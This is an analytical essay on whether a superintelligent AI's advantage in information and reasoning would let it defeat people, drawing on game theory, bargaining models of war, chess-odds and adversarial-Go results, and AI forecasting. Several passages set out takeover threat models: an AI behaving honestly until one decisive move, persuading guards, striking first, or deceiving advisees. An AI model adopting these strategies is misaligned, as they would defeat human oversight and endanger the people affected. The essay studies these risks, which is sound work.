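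A pair can do worse than its better member would alone. Suppose an adviser answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a minister answers 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on 63 questions and both wrong on 3. They will disagree on the other 34, and the adviser will be right on 27 of those. If the minister settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair will get 80 answers right, which is 10 more than she would get alone but 10 fewer than the adviser would. To beat the adviser, she would have to choose the right side in more than 27 of the 34 disagreements, which requires her to know when the adviser is likely to be wrong.

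The minister could also follow the adviser every time and score 90. People don't have to contribute anything to stay level with a hostile AI, as long as their own AI is just as good and they can trust it. But they would then no longer be making the decisions, much as in a gradual handover. The second view is more reassuring if people can keep making the decisions themselves and still stay level.

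Software engineering offers some evidence that people using AI can stay roughly level with it. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a July 2026 interview with Mounk, Narayanan says that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides their work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for it. He says AI has shortened the writing, and the other two parts have expanded to fill the time. Mounk asks whether this merely reflects the current stage of the technology. Another reason for caution is that a firm may keep an engineer because somebody has to take the blame when a system fails, even if the engineer knows nothing that the AI doesn't.

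There is clearer evidence from research that people still have knowledge to contribute. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. There were only two cases, and the judges were experts who had spent months on the same questions. Most decision-makers taking advice from an AI would know much less about the subject.

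### Checking an answer and finding one

A person who couldn't have thought of a plan may still be able to tell whether it is sound. Barak and Edelman take this idea from theoretical computer science, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can quickly check that 89 and 97 do. Their historical example is quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover and which undergraduates now learn. An AI adviser might likewise find an argument that no person would have found, then explain it well enough for a person to check.

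AI tools may help people most in computer security. Barak and Edelman suggest that people using them could greatly increase the amount of formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to behave as specified. Even a cleverer attacker can't break a valid proof, so it has to find something the proof doesn't cover, such as faulty hardware or an employee who will reveal a password. If people could protect their most sensitive systems this way, the AI's greater hacking skill would matter less, and they wouldn't have to foresee each attack.

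Advice about strategy is usually harder to check. There is no short proof that the queen sacrifice in the chess example is sound, or that one general deserves more trust than another. People can often check a forecast only after making the decision that depended on it. Checking therefore helps most with engineering problems and least with the long-term plans that matter most in a struggle for power. Barak and Edelman can reply that an AI's lead is also smallest for those plans, but that reply depends on their unmeasured curve.

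Checking an AI's work takes access as well as expertise. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter Kapoor and Narayanan named after their essay, that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Simple operating systems are a common student project, and many are online to copy. The group couldn't tell whether the agents had copied existing code, because Google hadn't released the prompt, the code or the records of the run.

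### When the adviser is unreliable

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a program that the American software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This helped predict sepsis in the old records, because doctors prescribe antibiotics to patients they believe have sepsis, but it was useless for warning a doctor who hadn't yet noticed anything.

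Hospitals see many patients with sepsis, so they can discover such a failure by counting. A government might need to ask an AI how a rival will respond to a threat only once in a decade. It would have to judge the AI on easier or more common questions and hope that the accuracy carried over. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) predicts that rare errors will keep AI unsuitable for settings that demand very high reliability until at least 2029. Kapoor wrote it with people who expect superintelligence much sooner than he does. An AI seeking power would also make rare errors, and one could expose it. But its opponents would have to rely on their AI advisers every day, while it might be able to wait for a moment that suited it.

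An adviser might also mislead people deliberately. Counting past errors helps people spot an adviser who makes random mistakes, but it wouldn't help them spot one who answered honestly for years and lied only about the question that mattered.

Barak and Edelman think people can avoid this by using systems trained only on short tasks. Their example is a language model trained to predict the next word. Such a model could improve its total score over a long text by writing "blah" again and again. The first few repetitions would score badly, but after about ten, the next "blah" would be easy to predict. Models don't do this because training rewards each prediction separately, so they don't learn to accept a loss now for a gain later. Barak and Edelman concede that short training tasks could produce long-term goals by accident, but they think preventing this is easier than giving an ambitious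 AI the right goals.

Other safeguards don't depend on the adviser's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, continuous monitoring, strict limits on what each system can access, and using simpler, more reliable programs to check the more capable ones. They don't recommend having a person approve every decision because they think that, in most cases, the person would end up approving everything without thought, or the organisation would lose to a less careful competitor.

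### Which premises have aged

Barak and Edelman base much of their case on how AI was trained in 2022. They could say then that reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a reward for good results, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. They expected long tasks to remain a fundamental obstacle. If the reward comes only at the end and every step carries a 1 percent risk of a dead end, about 37 percent of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about 4 in 100,000 get through 1,000. On the longer task, the program almost never reaches the reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. AlphaZero could go back to an earlier position and try a different move, which nobody can do in a real negotiation.

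Developers have since used reinforcement learning widely to train language models in mathematics and programming, so the premise that it has had little success outside games no longer holds. The reason behind that premise holds up better, because in both fields a computer can mark the answer and the program can try again thousands of times. These are short-term goals in Barak and Edelman's sense, and they predicted that AI would do best at goals that people can grade. But many of these tasks now take a long series of steps, so today's AI advisers no longer learn only from separate next-word predictions, and the "blah" example offers less reassurance about them.

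The length of the tasks that models can complete has changed even more. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. By May 2026 METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. According to METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024. Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and others put the doubling time at about four months.

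Sixteen hours is two working days, and the strategies that Barak and Edelman call long-term take years. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven more doublings, which AI would complete in a little over two years at one doubling every four months. This estimate depends on the trend continuing and on a year of programming being like a year of politics. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear criteria for success, and none involve rivals trying to hide their plans. The measurements are therefore evidence against the expectation that AI would stay limited to short pieces of work, but not against the claim that distant events are hard for everyone to predict.

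### Whether people would have comparable AI

The second view assumes that people's own AI would be nearly as good as their opponent's. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that no government could keep advanced AI to itself, because the methods are well known and AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for a nuclear weapon. They estimate that adversaries, especially states, can match the leading systems within months. Their point is that restrictions on AI wouldn't last, but it also implies that defenders who start behind could soon have systems like the leader's.

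A few months can still be a large gap when AI is improving quickly. With the horizon doubling every three to four months, a side that was six months behind would have systems that could handle tasks only about a quarter to a third as long. It would be even worse off if the most capable AI was unreleased, because people outside the laboratory couldn't study or copy it. The laboratory's own staff might have equally capable systems, but these would probably come from the same training methods as the AI that had turned against them, and perhaps have the same faults.

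People also have to put the AI to use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity, when factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs. In August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Of about 50 kinds of software that organisations use to predict people's behaviour, such as who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim, most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

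That slowness reassures people who fear for their jobs, but it weakens the claim that people using AI would stay level. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of adoption. They have human attackers in mind, but the point applies at least as strongly to a hostile AI, which wouldn't need to retrain staff or change procurement rules before using its own abilities. They propose spreading defences across society in advance, so that no single failure is decisive. Hospitals, power companies and ministries would then need AI tools for defence well before an attack, and these kinds of organisation adopt new technology most slowly.

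## The case that better information does not settle who wins

On the third view, resources, allies, force and time can outweigh a lead in knowledge. Hospitals and power companies that fell behind in AI might know less about their own computers than an attacker did, but they would still have the buildings, the staff and the keys to the switch room. Similarly, a whist player who can see every hand still loses if her own cards are low enough. This is partly why Carlsmith doesn't treat an AI's victory as certain.

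Knowledge takes time to become power, and rivals can use that time to prepare. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, uses the atomic bomb as an example. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb exploded only in July 1945. Wu thinks rivals usually need less time to become able to resist than the leader needs to become able to dominate. The seven years between fission and the bomb reflect the industry of the 1940s, though, and an AI with access to modern factories might need far fewer.

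Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a dispute over whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Some analysts fear that it could, by locating the country's submarines and mobile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures against such attempts. Rendall and his co-authors are much less confident that countermeasures would work. They think people could no more control a superintelligence determined to thwart them than small children could control an adult, partly because the superintelligence could persuade people to help it.

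So the third view depends on how easily an AI could use knowledge to get the other things. If it could talk guards into opening the armoury, holding the armoury would give people little protection. If such persuasion usually failed, or took years, people's head start in weapons and factories would be a large advantage. Even the conquistadors, a common example of a small force with superior knowledge and weapons, fought beside large numbers of local allies.

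### When knowing more does harm

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision-maker. His work implies that free information never lowers the result a lone decision-maker can expect. A farmer who receives a weather forecast can ignore it and sow on the day she would have chosen anyway. She may follow a good forecast and still be unlucky, but having it can't make her do worse on average.

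The same is true in a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Without the extra information, a player has a best strategy that guarantees a certain average score whatever the opponent does. The player can still use that strategy after getting the information, so the guaranteed score can't fall, even if the opponent knows about the information.

This reasoning fails when the players' interests partly overlap, because one may refuse to deal with another who knows too much. Suppose a firm is selling a used boiler that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The boiler is worth £5,000 to the firm if sound and £1,000 if faulty, and a buyer values it at 20 percent more in either case. If neither side knows its condition, the boiler is worth £3,000 on average to the firm and £3,600 to the buyer. They can agree on £3,300, and each gains £300 on average.

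Now suppose the firm has inspected the boiler, and the buyer knows this but can't see the report. At £3,300 the firm would sell only a faulty boiler, so the buyer refuses. The firm won't sell a sound one for less than £5,000, which is more than the buyer would pay without knowing its condition. Only faulty boilers are sold, at perhaps £1,100, and each side's average gain falls to £50. The firm would have done better without the inspection. It would also have done better if it could prove what the inspection found, because a sound boiler could then sell for £5,500 and the average gain would return to £300.

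### Why a secret can start a fight

Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* applies similar reasoning to armed conflict. War destroys things that both sides want, so they should prefer to divide the stakes beforehand roughly as the fighting would have. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises Fearon's two main explanations for why they may fight anyway. Each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement.

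In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to conflict between AI systems and people. Suppose each side has a 50 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of the stakes. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any deal that gave the AI between 40 and 60 percent. If they agree about the odds, the range of acceptable deals is always as wide as the share that war would destroy.

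Private information can prevent a deal even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the AI has an 80 percent chance of winning a war if it is strong and a 30 percent chance if it is weak. Only the AI knows which it is, and people consider the two equally likely. War would destroy 20 percent of the stakes, so a strong AI expects to get 64 percent of the original stakes by fighting, and a weak one expects 24 percent. People can make one final offer.

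If people offer 64 percent, the AI accepts whether it is weak or strong, and they keep 36 percent. If they offer 24 percent, a weak AI accepts and leaves them 76 percent, but a strong one fights and leaves them an average of 16 percent. The low offer gives them 46 percent on average, so it is the better choice, even though it leads to war half the time. Whenever war comes, both sides would have preferred a settlement that gave the AI, say, 70 percent.

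The AI doesn't benefit from its secret in this example either. If it had been as unsure of its strength as people were, it would have accepted 44 percent. With the secret it still gets 44 percent on average, while people's average falls from 56 percent to 46. A strong AI can't avoid the war by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement. It could prove its strength by revealing, for instance, the security hole it planned to use, but people would then close the hole.

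Even if the AI in this example knew everything about its opponents, the war would still happen because of what they don't know about it. Goldstein expects people to find it unusually hard to judge an AI's strength, because nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory, and there are no earlier wars between AI systems and people to learn from. He also expects people to be overconfident. A leader who thinks of AI systems as obedient tools may be certain of winning and see no reason to make an offer.

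The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives a reason for more optimism. Advanced AI systems may be much better than people at proving what they know and intend, for example by letting the other side inspect copies of themselves. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, studies how computer agents that can read one another's code might avoid the losses that private information causes. Such methods seem better suited to disputes between AI systems than to disputes between an AI and people, because people can't offer copies of themselves for inspection and might not understand a copy of a superintelligence well enough to be reassured by it.

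Perfect information wouldn't remove the problem of trust. If people expect an AI to become much stronger, they can't rely on it to keep a bargain it made while it was weak. They may therefore attack early, and the AI may strike first because it expects them to. Goldstein points out that some compromises would change who is stronger. For example, an AI that agreed to an off switch would give up much of its power to enforce the rest of the agreement. Better foresight might make an early fight more likely, since the side that foresees its own decline has the most reason to act before it happens.

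Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks models of bargaining do not apply when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, as when a person steps on an anthill. The argument therefore applies to a superintelligence only while its lead in knowledge has not yet given it a comparable lead in power. According to the third view, this period could be long, but people who expect a wide and decisive gap think it would be short.

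### How a secret wears out

In a zero-sum contest, a secret can't hurt its owner, but it can become worthless. The mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed this in the 1960s, in work for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In their example, one player chooses the top or bottom row of a table while the other chooses the left or right column. The table is equally likely to be in state A or state B, and only the row player knows which. The column player loses whatever the row player scores.

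| Row player's choice | State A, left | State A, right | State B, left | State B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The row player is like a thief who knows which of two warehouses holds the goods. The column player is like a guard who doesn't know and can watch only one warehouse each night. In state A the goods are in the north warehouse, and the thief succeeds by going north (top) while the guard watches the south (left). In state B the goods are in the south warehouse, and the thief succeeds by going south (bottom) while the guard watches the north (right).

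If they play once, the row player should choose top in state A and bottom in state B. If the column player chooses left with probability *q*, the row player scores *q* on average in state A and 1 − *q* in state B, which averages 1/2 over the two states. A row player who didn't know the state could toss a coin and would average 1/4, half as much.

Now suppose they play 100 rounds in the same state, and the column player sees every move but no scores. If the row player openly uses the secret, its first move reveals the state. From then on the column player chooses right in state A or left in state B, and the row player never scores again. The row player's average over the 100 rounds is 0.005, and in a longer series it would fall towards zero. If the row player instead ignored the secret and tossed a coin every round, it would average 1/4, the same as an uninformed player.

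A more cautious thief might try the right warehouse 60 percent of the time. That would raise the average to 0.3 in the first round, but the pattern would gradually reveal the secret. After 100 rounds, a guard who counted the visits could name the right warehouse with about 98 percent confidence. Aumann and Maschler proved that no mixture does better than 1/4 in the long run. The thief can still gain a little by tossing a coin for 99 rounds and using the secret in the last, which raises the average to 0.2525.

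But a secret keeps its value in a long contest if the other side can't respond to it. Suppose the row player loses a point wherever the table shows a 1. An informed row player can then always choose bottom in state A and top in state B, and never lose a point. The column player soon learns the state but can't use this knowledge. An uninformed row player would lose an average of 1/4 of a point per round against good play. By contrast, a software flaw that people could repair within a day of noticing it is more like the thief's secret. So was wartime codebreaking, because acting on a decoded message could prompt the enemy to change the code.

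A sudden seizure of power resembles a game with a single round, in which private information has its full value. In a rivalry that lasts for years, people can learn something each time an AI uses a secret, so the AI might do best to act as if it had no special knowledge until it makes one decisive move. People could then learn little from its good behaviour before that move.

The model fits a real struggle for power badly. Its players share no interests, whereas an AI and people might both want to avoid a ruinous war. Its rounds all count equally, but an early success in a real struggle could bring money or weapons that decided the outcome. A thief who could retire after one successful night would use the secret at once. The column player also knows the two possible states and understands what each move implies. People might not know what kind of secret to look for, and might not recognise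 the broken lock when they saw it.

The most important assumption for a superintelligence is that there is only one secret. If chance set a new state before every round, and the row player learned it each time, the column player could learn nothing useful from earlier moves, and the row player would average 1/2 indefinitely. A stolen file is a single secret, and it loses value as people work out what was in it. An AI that was better at inferring and predicting would keep learning things its rivals didn't know, so the theory is less reassuring about that kind of lead.

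### Chess without a rook

Aumann and Maschler also assume that both players reason perfectly and differ only in the facts they have. In chess, by contrast, both players see the whole board, so a strong program's advantage comes entirely from working out what follows from the position. The pieces are resources, so games in which the program starts without some of them show how much material better thinking can replace.

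The best evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers have adapted to play chess at odds, meaning it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. The project's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match in which Leela played without one knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in its three matches against grandmasters.

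Leela has since given larger odds in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players, lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. In a public challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela started without its queen and its opponents started without one knight. Titled players had played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, became the first to claim the prize for a winning score, beating Leela 20–14. Kaufman runs these programs and reports most of the results himself, although the games are public.

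People do much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which Leela gave a rook to players who had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, and none was a grandmaster. Grandmasters are usually rated above 2500. In blitz at the same odds, Leela had won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Kaufman estimates that Leela performed about 600 rating points worse in Jerusalem, a gap at which the stronger player would normally score about 97 percent. Leela still moved at blitz speed there, so only its opponents used the extra time.

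Kaufman estimates that in slow chess a human would need a rating of about 2400 for an even match at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds. There is little direct evidence about grandmasters at that speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced an eight-game match at knight odds in which Benjamin would have an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move. He won two games, lost one and drew five, though the developers improved the program soon afterwards.

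These results give some support to both sides. Better thinking can make up for a missing rook against the best players alive if they have to hurry, and the handicap Leela can overcome has grown quickly. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat it played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by another chess program, and some players who scored 90 to 92 percent lost. But people were far harder to beat when they had more time, and skill can make up for only so much missing material. A player with only a king can't win, because a king alone can't give checkmate. Whether a superintelligence would start with a disadvantage that skill could overcome depends on what people had already let it control.

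### The blind spot in Go programs

Superhuman Go programs have shown a different weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up which moves KataGo would favour in any position. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then to surround the ring and capture it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. The attacking program won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions per move.

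One of the paper's authors, an amateur Go player, learned the trick and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without computer help during the games. He had learned to reach a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged, but he hadn't become better than KataGo at Go in general. A human novice can easily learn to defend against the same attack.

KataGo's developer began adding such positions to the program's training in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this had solved the problem. They trained a new attacker that used a larger ring, and it won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found an unrelated way to get KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a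 position where the rules then prevented KataGo from recapturing.

Tseng and colleagues tried two repairs of their own. In the first, they put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo, the defender, learned to resist each new attack. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers. But a newly trained attacker won 81 percent of its games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, which is still enough for superhuman play. Training this attacker took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender. In the second repair, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different design, in case the old design was to blame, but ring attacks beat that version too.

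The repairs made the programs harder to beat, especially when they searched more positions. Still, KataGo played far above human level on average but worse than a novice in certain positions, and its developer couldn't remove the weakness even after learning of it. If a superintelligence had similar blind spots, people who knew much less might sometimes defeat it.

People would have to find an AI's blind spot before they could exploit it, and the Go researchers had unusually good conditions for finding one. They had a fixed copy of their opponent that did not learn from losing, and they could play as many practice games against it as their resources allowed. A laboratory could have the same advantages while it still controlled its AI, but people facing an AI that had escaped might have none of them. People's own AI systems could also have blind spots, and a hostile AI with access to copies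 of them could search for weaknesses in the same way.

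## What each side can observe and infer

An AI would need access to an opponent, or at least to records of what the opponent does, before it could search the opponent for weaknesses. How much it could learn from the records would depend on how well it reasons and on whether they contain the information it needs.

### What an AI could see and what people could keep from it

An AI's clearest advantage in observation is how much it can read. By 2025 several commercial language models accepted about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, or roughly 750,000 English words. A person would need 50 hours to read that much at 250 words a minute. An operator can also run many copies at the same time, with one reading a ministry's contracts while another reads its electricity bills. But models tend to miss more details as a text gets longer.

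Language models have been uneven at interpreting images. In 2025 the best ones could often place an ordinary outdoor photograph in the right region from the soil, plants and road markings, which few people can do, yet models of the same generation frequently misread the hands of a clock. Part of the reason is probably their training data, since the internet is full of photographs with known locations. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that no comparable collection of real examples exists for nuclear attacks. Engineers would have to use simulations to train a program to recognise one, which raises the risk of a serious error.

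An AI's other observations would depend on which cameras, phones, satellites and company networks it could reach. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer networks and nine that defenders do. Defenders decide how their network is laid out and can watch what happens on it, while attackers choose the target and the moment. Lohn finds no single answer to which side AI will help more, but notes that insiders can do a lot of damage with little technical skill because they already have access. An AI that handled a company's email, code and accounts would also be an insider, and might see as much of the network as the people guarding it.

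People can still observe a great deal that nobody records. Two ministers can leave their phones indoors and talk in the garden, and a caretaker may know that the spare key hangs behind the boiler, not in the cupboard shown on the plan. An AI could pay or persuade someone to listen in the garden, but it would depend on an informant who might lie or be caught. The people who run the AI's computers can also disconnect a camera or give it fake documents, and they may be able to inspect its internal workings. They have less control over what it sees once it can compare several independent sources.

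### The falling apple

An AI that reasoned well enough might need very few observations. The best-known statement of this idea is Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a story about a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star per second, in what looks like a coded signal. The signal lasts a month and a half and carries about 4.2 million bits, and a second batch arrives ten years later. Each batch is a single picture, like one frame of a film. From the first frame, scientists theorise that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. They start working out the laws of motion from the second, make a major correction after the third, and predict the fifth almost exactly. The senders think so slowly that they never realise how much people have understood. People eventually trick one of them into mixing chemicals that build machines in the senders'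 world.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very inefficient use of what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that, in theory, one bit of data, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the probability assigned to the remaining hypotheses. Even within that limit, thirty perfectly chosen bits could pick out one hypothesis from a billion, and a webcam frame contains far more than thirty.

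titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 with *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* He grants that the first few frames would teach the AI a lot. Two frames of a slightly rotating apple might be enough to infer that solid objects exist in three dimensions, and a third would allow it to consider acceleration. But the returns diminish quickly, because the twenty-first frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

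The frames would also fit many theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an enormous mass somewhere outside the picture, so an AI that preferred simple explanations might rank it low. Watching two apples fall side by side wouldn't help, because they don't visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their gravity would move each only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A light breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The physicist Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind to measure such a force. Finding evidence that favoured general relativity over Newton's theory required telescopes and a solar eclipse.

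titotal then reveals that his own pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer animations, whose programs contained neither theory of gravity. An AI that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world it was looking at. People who control an AI's only camera could mislead it in a similar way, although they would have to keep every invented scene consistent with everything else it knew.

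Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than it first appears. Yudkowsky says only that the AI would be considering general relativity, and a mind that knew enough mathematics could put the theory on a list of possible laws without much evidence. titotal takes him to mean that the AI would think the theory fairly probable. His objections to that stronger claim are convincing, and it is the claim that matters for action, since an engineer can't build anything from a list of a thousand possible laws. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes a fairer trial of the general idea, in which an AI that hasn't seen a famous discovery would have to reach the same insight from the data available beforehand.

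A real superintelligence wouldn't need to rediscover physics, because it could read a textbook, and titotal agrees that no real system would be as restricted as the one with the webcam. It would be more likely to lack particular facts, such as which engineer could cut its power. It could infer some of these from rotas, old emails and the layout of the building, but not others. Yudkowsky's own list of limits includes the rule that an observation carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. If a guard chose a ten-digit code by rolling a ten-sided die for each digit, an AI that had read everything the guard ever wrote would still face ten billion equally likely codes, unless it could also see the keypad being used.

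### How many flips it takes

Many useful facts show up only as slight tendencies. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51 percent of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely at the start. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by 1.02, and each tail multiplies them by 0.98. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so the best anyone can do is count the heads.

| Flips observed | How often the best possible guess is right |
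|---|---|
| 100 | 54 percent |
| 10,000 | 84 percent |
| 27,000 | 95 percent |

Telling a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time from a fair one takes about ten thousand flips, and a superintelligence that saw only the flips would need as many as a person would. An AI would likewise need about ten thousand conversations to learn whether a new message raises the share of people who obey it from 50 to 51 percent. A system that talks to millions of people a day could find out within hours, while a human campaigner might never find out. The AI's advantage would then come from having more conversations to learn from. For rare events, such as wars between major powers, neither side has nearly that many cases.

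Even with the coin, better reasoning reduces the number of flips needed. An observer who fixes the number in advance needs 27,000 flips to be right 95 percent of the time, while one who stops as soon as the odds reach 19 to 1 either way needs only about 13,000 on average for the same accuracy. Looking at something other than the flips might save many more. For example, if a machine is tossing the coin, a good engineer might find the cause of a bias by opening the machine.

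An observer who can choose the questions may need far fewer of them. Suppose one of 1,024 successive changes to a program introduced a fault. A programmer who checks the changes one by one in random order will need about 500 tests on average. If she instead tests the version halfway through the sequence, she can rule out half the changes, and by repeating this she will find the fault in ten tests. Each test then yields one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no answer can give. Programmers already use this method, so an AI would have an advantage over people only where good questions are hard to think of, such as when deciding which of a thousand employees to interview and what to ask them.

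Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* treats this ability to learn from small amounts of data as the main measure of how capable an AI is. Even a modest difference in this ability can add up. Suppose each day's observations let an AI rule out half the remaining explanations of what its opponents are doing, while people can rule out only a quarter of those for what the AI is doing. Starting from a billion explanations, the AI would be down to one after 30 days and people after 73. That 43-day lead could decide a sudden seizure of power, but it would matter much less in a rivalry lasting ten years.

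However, the more informative observations often require action. Cavendish had to build his apparatus, and an AI might have to order equipment, probe a network or question an employee. People could observe any of these actions, so an AI that wanted to stay hidden might have to settle for worse information.

### Whether AI would make war transparent

The dispute over whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power depends largely on whether AI could find weapons hidden in submarines and on trucks. A country that can still retaliate after a surprise attack has a second-strike capability, which makes attacking it very dangerous, even for a better-informed enemy. If AI could locate all the weapons, better observation could become a military advantage.

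In 1996 the chief of the US Air Force, Ronald Fogleman, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that computers can't be relied on to provide this ability, however powerful they become. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, sets out his reasons.

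Battlefield reports may be false, because a sensor can fail or an enemy can plant a story about troop movements. An analyst needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and the data used to build that theory may also be false. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than the five missiles the system had detected. This background knowledge helped him more than further readings from the same faulty system would have.

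Geist's other reason is that the computation required can grow faster than the data. If each of 50 reports may be either true or false, there are about a million billion combinations. A computer that checks a billion per second would need 13 days to go through them all, and with 60 reports it would need 36 years. Lin points out that results of this kind hold only for the hardest cases. Many real situations may be easier, and a program can often find an approximate answer quickly if its designers understand the problem well. So Geist's argument is a reason to doubt that an AI would be guaranteed perfect awareness, but the AI could still build a much better picture than its opponents have.

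Deception seems a stronger obstacle, because it can improve along with sensing. When radar made bombers visible, air forces began to fly low, jam the signals and scatter strips of metal that look like aircraft on a radar screen. The hiding side also knows its own equipment better than the searcher does and can test its decoys privately. Geist expects AI to be most useful to that side. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), a review of Geist's book of the same title, describes the "fog-of-war machines" that Geist imagines, which would combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception.

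*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the opposing case that AI could make hidden weapons affordable to find. Pimpale thinks finding them is physically possible but has always been too expensive. By the mid-2030s, he argues, AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth, because so much of that cost is engineering, paperwork and other intellectual work. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford a dense network of radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine and could also look for missile trucks. Other satellites could use pulses of light to find submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow them. The country being watched could build more submarines and decoys, but without comparable AI it would still pay the old prices.

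Pimpale adds in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their missile trucks at their bases in peacetime. Tracking the trucks on the road therefore matters only if the defender has had some warning and sent them out.

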